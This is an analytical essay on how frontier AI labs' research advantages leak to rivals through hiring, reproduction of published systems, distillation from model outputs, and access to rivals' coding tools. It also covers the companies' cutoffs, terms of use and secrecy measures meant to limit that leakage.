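Meta looks like a test of how much a company can gain by hiring researchers from leading labs. It spent heavily to bring well-known researchers into its superintelligence group, led by Alexandr Wang, and the group's Muse Spark model came out in April 2026. If Meta had lacked only what such researchers know, it should have caught up quickly.

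But Meta already had a lot of compute, more than half as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If Muse Spark had been the best model in the world, the reason might have been the recruits' knowledge, or it might have been that Meta could run far more experiments than most labs. A disappointing model would be just as hard to interpret, because several recruits left soon after they arrived, some for OpenAI, and a new group needs time to learn to work together. Those who stayed also had to rebuild the tools and routines they had used elsewhere.

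A cleaner test would compare labs that had similar amounts of compute but hired different numbers of people from the leading labs. Even this comparison would be hard to make fairly, because researchers choose employers partly for their compute. An accident like Michigan's that changed how easily researchers could move, but not how much compute their employers had, would be better evidence than another round of expensive hiring.

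### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

A lab can also learn about a rival's work without hiring anyone. Wang's first explanation for how secrets get out was San Francisco parties, where people who studied or worked together talk. George Hotz, a guest on Wang's podcast, disclosed that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts before OpenAI said anything about its design. Wang also described researchers who pick up an idea in conversation and publish it under a new name. He thought any valuable idea would get out in such a small community.

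The reproduction of AlphaFold 2 shows how much rivals can do with a few public clues. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of building blocks. Within about seven months of its release, a small academic team had produced a similar system called RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 compared related protein sequences, processed them with attention, and built the three-dimensional structure in a final module, all trained as one system. The team didn't know the exact architecture, the loss functions or the training tricks, which DeepMind published in July 2021 on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

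On the proteins from the CASP14 prediction contest, RoseTTAFold averaged a TM-score of 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. Epoch AI read both numbers off a chart, so the last digit is uncertain, but a gap of about ten points is large. That gap is a reasonable first guess at the value of the details that RoseTTAFold's team didn't have, though DeepMind's engineers may also have been better at this kind of work.

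RoseTTAFold took four weeks to train on 64 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Based on assumptions about how efficiently the team ran the chips, Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2. Both numbers are very small by current standards. The 2023 language model in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis used about nine times as much compute as RoseTTAFold. An academic group could find the missing details by trial and error because each trial took little compute. A follower that tried to fill in the details of a frontier language model in the same way would need many more chips.

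### The labs that followed o1

Reasoning models are a closer parallel to what frontier labs do now. After OpenAI announced o1, the first of them, several labs released their own within months. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks, which it finds plausible. Even if this is true, two weeks would understate the lag, because OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it.

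The followers may also have already been training language models by reinforcement learning, which was not a new idea, and might have built reasoning models without hearing about o1. The quick succession of releases therefore shows that a leader's advantage can be short, but not how much of that is due to leaks rather than independent discovery, since the two look much the same from outside.

Some followers used much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek's R1 and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. This comparison says little about the cost of learning to make models reason. The guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training was cheap by comparison, so the tenfold difference comes mostly from the models the two labs started with. It also leaves out the failed experiments on both sides. (Distillation can save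 a follower further compute.)

### Why it helps to know that something works

Epoch AI compares these cases to the four-minute mile. Once one lab shows that something is possible, others put much more effort into doing it. An announcement can shorten rivals' search even if it doesn't explain the method.

Suppose, for example, that a lab is considering ten approaches to a problem. It believes there is a 20% chance that exactly one of them works and an 80% chance that none does. Each approach costs $10 million to test, and a success would be worth $200 million. The first test has a 2% chance of success, so it is worth $4 million on average. That is less than it costs, so the lab spends its money on something else.

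Then a rival announces that it has solved the problem, and the lab concludes that one of its ten approaches must work. The first test now has a 10% chance of success and is worth $20 million, so the lab goes ahead. On average it will need 5.5 tests, at a cost of $55 million.

The announcement also helps the lab persevere. Suppose the first five tests fail. Without the announcement, the lab would believe there was only an 11% chance that any of the remaining five would work, and its managers would probably give up. With it, they know that one of the five will work, so each has a 20% chance.

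A clue about the method shortens the list of approaches to test. If the rival's product or a former employee's remark rules out half of the ten approaches, the average number of tests falls from 5.5 to 3. The RoseTTAFold team knew both that the problem was solvable and the outline of the solution.

In practice the lab learns less than this from the announcement. The working method may not be on its list, or may work only with data or a scale of training that the lab doesn't have. Mixture of experts was publicly known after Hotz's disclosure, but Fanelli estimated that a model with GPT-4's rumoured dimensions needed 43 H100s just to run.

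Compute also affects how quickly a lab can respond. A lab with enough chips can test all ten approaches at once and have its answer after one round of experiments, while a lab that can run only one test at a time will need 5.5 rounds on average. If a round takes a month, the lab with more chips catches up an average of 4.5 months earlier. The same announcement therefore helps that lab more, which may partly explain why the largest labs seem to copy one another so quickly.

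### Ideas also move towards the leaders

The most important objection to the idea that leakage narrows the leaders' advantage is that knowledge leaks in both directions. Epoch AI accepts that followers learn a lot from leaders, but points out that leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their models. The big labs still read the academic literature. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but many leave universities, which have very little compute, for the big labs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States. Many of the leading labs' offices are also close together around San Francisco, so these labs probably hear more gossip than a lab in Hangzhou does.

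Copying also takes time. Even a follower that learned every method on the day of a model's release would need its own final training run, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example, while the leader keeps improving. Epoch AI concludes that copying probably can't close a tenfold gap in compute.

That conclusion is about whether a follower can match the leader's models. Leakage could still reduce the leader's research advantage. Suppose that over some period the leader's discoveries make its training three times as efficient, while the follower's discoveries make its training 1.5 times as efficient. Suppose also that the discoveries are all different and their gains multiply.

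| Who learns from whom | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither learns from the other | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Each learns everything from the other | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Only the follower learns | 3 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| Only the leader learns | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

When ideas flow equally well in both directions between the leader and a rival, the leader's research advantage disappears, because the lab that discovers less has more to learn from the other. The leader still has more chips, and it benefits more from any shared idea that works better at larger scale.

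The last row should worry followers. A lab that publishes its methods while the leader keeps its own methods secret can end up further behind than if nobody had shared anything. DeepSeek has taken that risk by publicly describing its more efficient attention and reinforcement learning methods. A follower in this position depends heavily on departing researchers and other leaks to learn about the leader's methods.

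## How much can a rival gain by training on a leader's outputs?

Distillation lets a follower benefit from a leader's research without learning its methods, as long as the follower can get answers from the leader's model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the model that provides the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, but when a rival distils the leader's model, the leader has in effect paid for part of the rival's training.

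### What an outsider can copy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then picks one. In the strict form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Training adjusts the student to reduce

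−Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The total is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

An outsider normally can't do this. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't provide the information it requires. The outsider gets only the text and has to fine-tune the student on that. If the teacher's next token was w, training reduces

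−log q(w)

which raises the student's probability for that one token. Averaged over enough answers from the teacher, the two formulas give the same result, but a single answer carries much less information than the full probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. In strict distillation the student sees all three numbers at once. An outsider sees one word, and would need almost 300 samples from the same point in the text to estimate the 25% to within five percentage points.

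Most people now use "distillation" for both forms. Strict distillation passes on the teacher's whole ranking of alternatives, while sampled answers pass on only what the teacher tends to write. In either form the student acquires behaviour, and its developer doesn't find out how the teacher acquired it. For example, a lab that had only the answers of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 could not have worked out that DeepSeek trained it with group relative policy optimisation, or that the researchers had tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately and given that up. (DeepSeek published both, but OpenAI published much less about o1.)

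Distillation therefore leaks capability more than algorithmic insight. A lab that copies a skill without learning the method behind it can't apply that method to later models or improve on it, so it has to train on the leader's outputs again when the leader's next model is better. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In November 2024, they warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced labs, according to The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

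The distinction between capability and insight blurs when models help with research. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that a distilled model gives its owner a better starting point for developing the next one. If copied programming skill speeds up the follower's own experiments, the follower may gain some insights that the teacher never provided.

### The models that learned from R1

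DeepSeek made the most informative public measurement of distillation by distilling its own model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. Epoch AI estimates that the data came to around 4 billion tokens. These models had no reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning.

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on a single attempt. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science.

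| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both mathematics tests, though neither was a reasoning model. It did much worse than both on GPQA, probably because the science questions require factual knowledge that a small model can't store. Size was not the only factor in the students' performance, since a Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly less than the Qwen student with 32 billion.

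The fine-tuning itself took little compute. One pass through the data takes about 8 × 10^20 operations for the 32-billion-parameter student, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. This figure excludes Alibaba's pre-training of the Qwen model, which took far more compute than the fine-tuning, and the compute R1 used to write the answers.

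To test whether the same 32-billion-parameter model could learn to reason without a teacher, DeepSeek also trained a second copy by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It reached 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled copy. A smaller model can thus learn by imitation what it would struggle to discover by trial and error. This isn't quite a fair test of what a follower could do on its own, because labs normally combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve the distilled models too.

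Epoch AI treats these students as examples of strict distillation, in which the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning on generated samples, which an outsider can do. The results are therefore more relevant to rivals than Epoch AI's description implies. However, the samples came from a model whose full reasoning anyone can read, whereas OpenAI and Google hide most of their models' reasoning. A rival that sees only a final answer or a summary of the reasoning has less to imitate.

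### How much compute it saves

How much compute distillation appears to save depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with ordinary models and found that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach the same GPQA score, and multiple orders of magnitude less to reach the same MATH score. A follower that cares only about competition mathematics can save a great deal of compute, but it may not save as much if it wants a broadly capable model.

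Epoch AI gave two examples for broader abilities. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they learned from. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks. Unlike a rival, OpenAI can also train on the larger models' full output probabilities, so a rival would probably save less.

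Epoch AI tentatively concluded in April 2026 that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It considered distillation the most convincing way that labs with little compute might keep up. Leaders and followers learn methods from each other, but a leader has less to gain from training on a weaker model's outputs.

Distillation affects the leader's research advantage less than these factors suggest. Suppose a follower spends 20% of its R&D compute on final training runs, between the shares Denain and Wu found for Z.ai and MiniMax. If distillation cuts the compute for those runs to a quarter, it frees 15% of the total. Moving that to experiments raises research compute from 80% to 95%, an increase of 19%. With a compute exponent β of 0.5, research then goes about 9% faster. The follower gains much more if the teacher's answers also replace experiments,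 for instance by removing the need to search for good training data, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

Epoch AI gives several reasons why the saving might be smaller in practice. One is that very small students can't absorb everything, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Another is that developers may tune distilled models to well-known benchmarks, so that the scores overstate the models' ability on other tasks.

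Reinforcement learning limits the saving further. Lambert explains in Interconnects that most of the compute for this stage goes to generating the model's own attempts at tasks, and another model's attempts can't replace them. A follower can use the teacher to help write tasks or grade answers, but it still needs chips and training environments. Using a teacher's answers is also a research problem, since some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse.

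Lambert sees distillation partly as a way to get more compute. A lab with more money than chips can pay for answers that a stronger model produced on another company's chips, without committing to a large cluster in advance. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that developers like being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query repeatedly.

A student model can outperform its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good internal distillation from versions of Opus. But Anthropic controlled both models and could combine distillation with its own newer methods. A rival would need its own improvements to overtake the model it learned from.

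### The scale of copying alleged in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, cited disclosures from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic's in her April testimony to the US Senate.

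Seven months later Anthropic reported much larger numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five labs:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
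| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range Lambert used for the February figures, that would be 2 trillion to 5 trillion tokens. Even the low end is 100 times the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset.

But an exchange with Claude isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot saved at least some of the results. Alibaba also used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning and to study model architectures. This last use is closer to hiring an extra researcher than to distillation, and it could help Alibaba find new methods.

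Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using the reasoning it collected to train three versions of its Qwen models. Anthropic also says its own research showed significant gains from training on fewer exchanges than these labs collected. That is plausible, since DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples for the models it trained on R1's outputs. However, Anthropic's report gives no scores or sample sizes from its own research.

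In September, the US government went further than Anthropic. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The agencies assert that distillation has made development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't estimate by how much. They infer its central role largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the labs wanted the data but not how much they gained from it.

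In the advisory, the agencies list a dozen American models whose outputs DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, which might explain some of the entries, but GPT-5 also came out after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, but the error is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's details.

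On 12 October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The figure covers only the extraction that Anthropic could detect from its own models, and it measures copying of Claude's reasoning, not its ordinary answers.

Even a 99% fall might leave a follower with useful data. If it applied to all 190 million exchanges, 1.9 million would remain, more than twice the number of samples in DeepSeek's experiment. But those exchanges would be less useful than R1's samples if they lacked the full reasoning, and copying a wide range of skills probably takes more examples than copying mathematical reasoning.

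### Denials, doubts and interests

China has publicly rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). According to a US official whom The Standard quotes indirectly, Chinese officials at private meetings in Chengdu in July defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October statement.

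Distillation is a standard technique, and American companies have used Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that Thinking Machines Lab used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to create early training data for its own model, Inkling. But the fact that distillation is common doesn't answer Anthropic's claim that the labs obtained the data through fraudulent accounts, or show how much they gained.

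In February, Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, though he thought the data Moonshot and MiniMax had collected could meaningfully help theirs. Anthropic's July count for DeepSeek is about 80 times the February figure, so his judgement of DeepSeek may be out of date, but his arguments about reinforcement learning and unsuitable teacher models don't depend on the number of exchanges.

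DeepSeek's own results also suggest that distillation doesn't explain everything. Before R1, the researchers trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's. The underlying model could still have picked up other models' reasoning from text on the web, so the researchers also applied reinforcement learning to a small Qwen mathematics model released before o1. That model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason without a leader's reasoning traces, though the evidence is DeepSeek's own account of its training.

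The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with these labs and has long supported American limits on chip exports to China. Opponents can cite the progress of Chinese labs as evidence that the limits don't work. Anthropic replied in February that this progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that distillation therefore strengthens the case for restricting chips. OpenAI and Google would also gain if governments acted against cheaper competitors.

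The counts could still be right, since Anthropic can see the traffic to its own models better than anyone else can and has described the campaigns in some detail. But it usually can't see what a rival did with the answers, so it has stronger evidence of how much was copied than of how much the rival gained.

The labs' behaviour suggests that they valued the data. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model. Alibaba probably wouldn't have collected 151 million exchanges if its researchers had found them useless. Still, data can be worth collecting without being the main reason for a lab's progress, especially if the lab can't buy the chips it would otherwise use.

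### How to measure the effect

Anthropic's October safeguards may provide a natural experiment. If Claude's outputs were important to the Chinese labs, those that relied on them most should now improve more slowly than those that relied on them less. The effect would take time to appear, because the labs can keep using data they have already collected. They may also switch to training on other models' outputs. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up copying the cyber skills of one Claude model and turned to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model.

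The US government complicated the comparison on 16 November by announcing further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. If Chinese labs slow down in 2027, both measures will be possible explanations. Comparing different skills within the same lab might help separate their effects. A chip shortage should slow progress in most areas, whereas losing access to the leader's outputs should do the most harm to skills the lab had been copying, such as programming and tool use. That contrast will be weaker if Anthropic is right that copied reasoning also improves performance on many other tasks.

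Researchers could learn more from a controlled experiment. They would take several copies of one pre-trained model and train some of them on a million, 10 million or 100 million answers from a stronger "teacher" model. All the copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning and take tests that the developers hadn't seen. The researchers could then add compute to a copy trained without the teacher until it caught up, and report the extra compute as the compute-equivalent gain from distillation. They would need to run the experiment both with and without the teacher's full reasoning, because Anthropic's safeguards are meant to protect that reasoning.

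Evidence from the order in which skills appear is easier to gather. A lab can't distil a skill from a model before it has access to that model's outputs, so any skill that a Chinese lab demonstrates first must have come from somewhere else. It is harder to interpret a skill that appears in a follower's models soon after the leader's release, as with the reasoning models that followed o1, because copying the leader's answers is only one possible explanation.

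## Can a leading lab keep its tools and methods from rivals?

A rival can benefit from a leader's model without training anything on its answers. Models such as Anthropic's Claude now write code and run experiments, and other AI labs can buy access to them like any other customer. Until January 2026, staff at Elon Musk's AI company xAI were using Claude through Cursor, an AI coding program, to speed up their own development, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*.

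### A tool that rivals can buy

Suppose a leader does research twice as fast as a follower, and then develops a model that makes any lab's research 30% faster. If the leader keeps the model to itself, it works 2.6 times as fast as the follower. If the follower buys access, both labs speed up by 30% and the ratio goes back to 2. The follower doesn't learn how the leader made the model by buying access, and it loses the speedup if the leader stops selling to it.

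Nobody has published a good measurement of the real speed-up. When xAI lost access to Claude, its co-founder Tony Wu told staff to expect "a hit on productivity" (Sherwood News, *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*), but he gave no figure. In the same month, a Google engineer wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had taken an hour to generate what her team built the year before. She later added context (PPC Land, *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams*), and a person who has already spent a year on a problem can also describe it unusually well. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the frontier labs' gains from running more AI on their own research were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years.

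Price limits how much of the gain a follower can buy. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written for its GPT-6.2 Sol model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). At those prices, a researcher whose AI agents read 50 million tokens and wrote 5 million every working day would run up about $37,500 in fees a year. That is about a tenth of a junior research scientist's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic, which Epoch AI puts at roughly $350,000, but 19% to 38% of the pay at DeepSeek. The fees could be much lower in practice, because OpenAI heavily discounts text that the model has recently processed.

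Few labs would deny their researchers a useful tool at that price. The price matters more to a follower that wants thousands of agents working day and night. The leader pays only for the chips, while a follower also pays the leader's margin. That margin could make the same amount of AI research labour three to five times as expensive for the follower, based on Dylan Patel's figures for Anthropic.

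The leader can also sell a less useful version of its model than the one it uses itself. Patel complained that Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model so much that his firm couldn't use it to make AI models run more efficiently, a task that matters to every AI lab. He also said the trading firm Jane Street had an exclusive contract for an "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was also using internally. A follower that can buy only the standard mode waits longer for each step an agent must finish before starting the next.

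Some followers limit their own use of rivals' tools. Google bars most of its employees from using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex because of security concerns, although they can request exceptions, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*. An engineer who gives a rival's model access to secret code sends that code to the rival's computers, so knowledge could leak towards the leader.

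Meta is building its own replacements for Claude Code and Codex. Mann, in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation*, reports that it strictly limits how the engineers doing this work use the two tools. Meta has also asked thousands of engineers to work with its in-house agent, MetaCode, and correct the agent's mistakes. The Information reports that Meta will use those corrections to train its next model. The engineers may be using a worse tool for now to help Meta build a better model.

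### Terms of use and cutoffs

The simplest way for a leading lab to keep rivals from using its models to build competing ones is to forbid it. Anthropic's terms bar customers from using its service to "build a competing product or service", including by training competing models, as quoted by The American Bazaar. Such a rule is easy to write, but the lab has to find out who is breaking it. Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

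A lab that finds a rival among its customers can cut off the rival's access, as Anthropic did three times in eight months. In June 2025 it gave Windsurf, a coding tool company, less than five days' notice when OpenAI was interested in buying the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The State of AI, a news site.

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic calling this use a direct violation of its terms. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI called its use "industry standard" and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

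The third was the cutoff of xAI in January 2026. Wu told his staff that it was part of a policy covering all of Anthropic's major competitors. A ban on a company is hard to enforce against its individual employees. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes an allegation that xAI kept collecting Claude's outputs through personal accounts and another coding service. Wu also said the cutoff would push xAI to develop its own coding products. A leader that refuses to sell to a rival may therefore end up with a stronger competitor.

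### OpenAI and Cursor

Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and on 14 August it completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor. OpenAI had been supplying Cursor with models for nearly four years. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would stop on 12 November and provide no new models in the meantime. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI made this decision because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms, given how Musk's companies had behaved in the past.

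The threat was fairly weak. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its traffic. Developers could also have kept using them in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud service, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised to keep adding compute for Claude in Cursor, Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports. Anthropic had earlier cut off Windsurf and xAI, but it was now willing to supply a tool that xAI's owner controlled. Anthropic also rents compute from SpaceX, according to Patel, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

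On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models, including Astra, its most capable line, in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. These may make distillation harder, but SpaceX would still benefit if its researchers used Astra to debug experiments, even without training a model on Astra's answers.

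A cutoff achieves little when another lab sells a similar model. Suppose the leader's model makes research 30% faster and the next-best model makes it 25% faster. A follower that loses access to the leader's model switches to the next-best one, and its research slows by only 4%. With a compute exponent β of 0.5, the leader's research slows by the same amount if lost sales reduce its research compute by 7.5%. If the follower had no substitute, its research would slow by 23%, and the leader would have to lose more than 41% of its research compute to slow down more than the follower.

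According to a rumour Patel repeated, Meta at one point accounted for as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. If losing that revenue had reduced Anthropic's research compute by 10%, cutting off Meta would have been a mistake in the first case and worthwhile in the second. The loss could have been smaller if Anthropic was short of capacity, because it could have sold the capacity Meta had been using to other customers.

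### Acting together

A cutoff would be more effective if every lab with a comparable model refused the same customer. The labs haven't gone that far, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, published in April 2026, compares this to the way cybersecurity firms exchange data on attacks. Sharing this information should help when a distiller blocked by one lab moves to another, as Anthropic says Z.ai did.

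The companies share less information than they might because they aren't sure what competition law allows. An agreement on which customers to refuse would probably be even riskier legally. Shared detection is also designed to catch distillation, which produces unusual patterns of requests. It is less suited to spotting an engineer at a rival lab who asks Claude Code to fix a program, because that request looks much like any other programmer's.

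In 2025 Anthropic also imposed a broader ban, blocking companies under Chinese control from using Claude, but it says several Chinese labs were still using the model heavily in 2026. The ban makes access riskier and less convenient for those labs, but Anthropic also gives up sales to Chinese-owned businesses that have no interest in building a rival model.

### Holding back the best models

A leader can avoid these enforcement problems by not releasing its best model. When Patel gave his interview, OpenAI hadn't released Astra, and Anthropic was holding back a model widely thought to be the next version of Mythos. He attributed both decisions to safety concerns and regulation. Governments can also intervene directly. On 12 June 2026, three days after publicly releasing its latest models, Anthropic suspended customers' access to them following a government order, according to The Information's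 *Anthropic Suspends Customers’ Access to Latest Models After Government Order* (2026).

A model that a lab withholds for safety doesn't necessarily help the lab's own research. The leader gains a research advantage over its rivals only if its own staff can use the model while outsiders can't, and Patel said that OpenAI wasn't using Astra widely even internally at that time. A lab may also withhold a model for both safety and competitive advantage. Patel named both, along with regulation, as reasons why Anthropic might keep its best model to itself.

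Withholding a model can be very expensive. If a lab doesn't release its best work, Patel argued, other companies' models become competitive with what it does sell, and its revenue per megawatt stalls or falls. His figures for that revenue range from $30 million to over $60 million a year at different points in the interview. To see what this could mean, take a lab with 1,000 megawatts that pays $13 million a year for each and uses 40% of them to serve customers:

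| Revenue per megawatt used for serving | Total revenue | Left after paying for all compute |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $20 billion | $7 billion |
| $40 million | $16 billion | $3 billion |
| $25 million | $10 billion | −$3 billion |

These figures leave out salaries and all other costs except compute. If the lab earned $50 million per megawatt used to serve customers, it could rent another 540 megawatts at its current price with the money left over. At $25 million, its revenue wouldn't cover the cost of the compute it already has. It breaks even at $32.5 million. A lab that served customers with only 27% of its compute, the upper estimate for Anthropic in early 2026, would need $48 million per megawatt to break even.

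If a lab withholds a model, investors can replace the lost revenue for a while. But Patel says SpaceX has been charging $25 million to $40 million per megawatt of ready-to-use capacity, and a lab can outbid others at those prices only if it earns more than they do. The more a lab depends on such purchases to stay ahead in compute, the more it loses by withholding a model.

### Keeping the methods secret

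A lab that sells its models can still try to hide how it makes them. Hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI and Google do, hampers anyone trying to distill the model, but also makes it harder for ordinary customers to find where a long task went wrong.

Labs can also publish less. OpenAI's scaling laws for pre-training and the Chinchilla correction to them were public, so any lab could use them. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Amodei that reinforcement learning has no equivalent public laws. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees steady gains from longer training on a wide variety of tasks, and that other companies had published such results for mathematics contests. Followers therefore know that more reinforcement learning helps, but they may still have to run their own experiments to learn how much improvement to expect from a given amount of compute, or how best to divide compute between pre-training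 and reinforcement learning.

Secrecy makes recruitment harder, because papers let researchers build a reputation outside their own company. A lab that forbids publishing probably has to offer something else, such as higher pay or more compute, which the richest labs can most easily afford. If a lab does publish, outsiders may improve its methods and share what they find, although its rivals can use those improvements as well.

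A lab can limit leaks by telling each team only what it needs to know. If a lab divided its insights evenly among four sealed teams, a researcher who left for a rival could take only about a quarter of them. But teams that can't see one another's results will repeat one another's experiments. If a fifth of all experiments became duplicates, the lab would in effect lose a fifth of its research compute, and with β at 0.5, its research would be about 11% slower. The teams might also miss improvements that work well together, a loss this estimate doesn't count.

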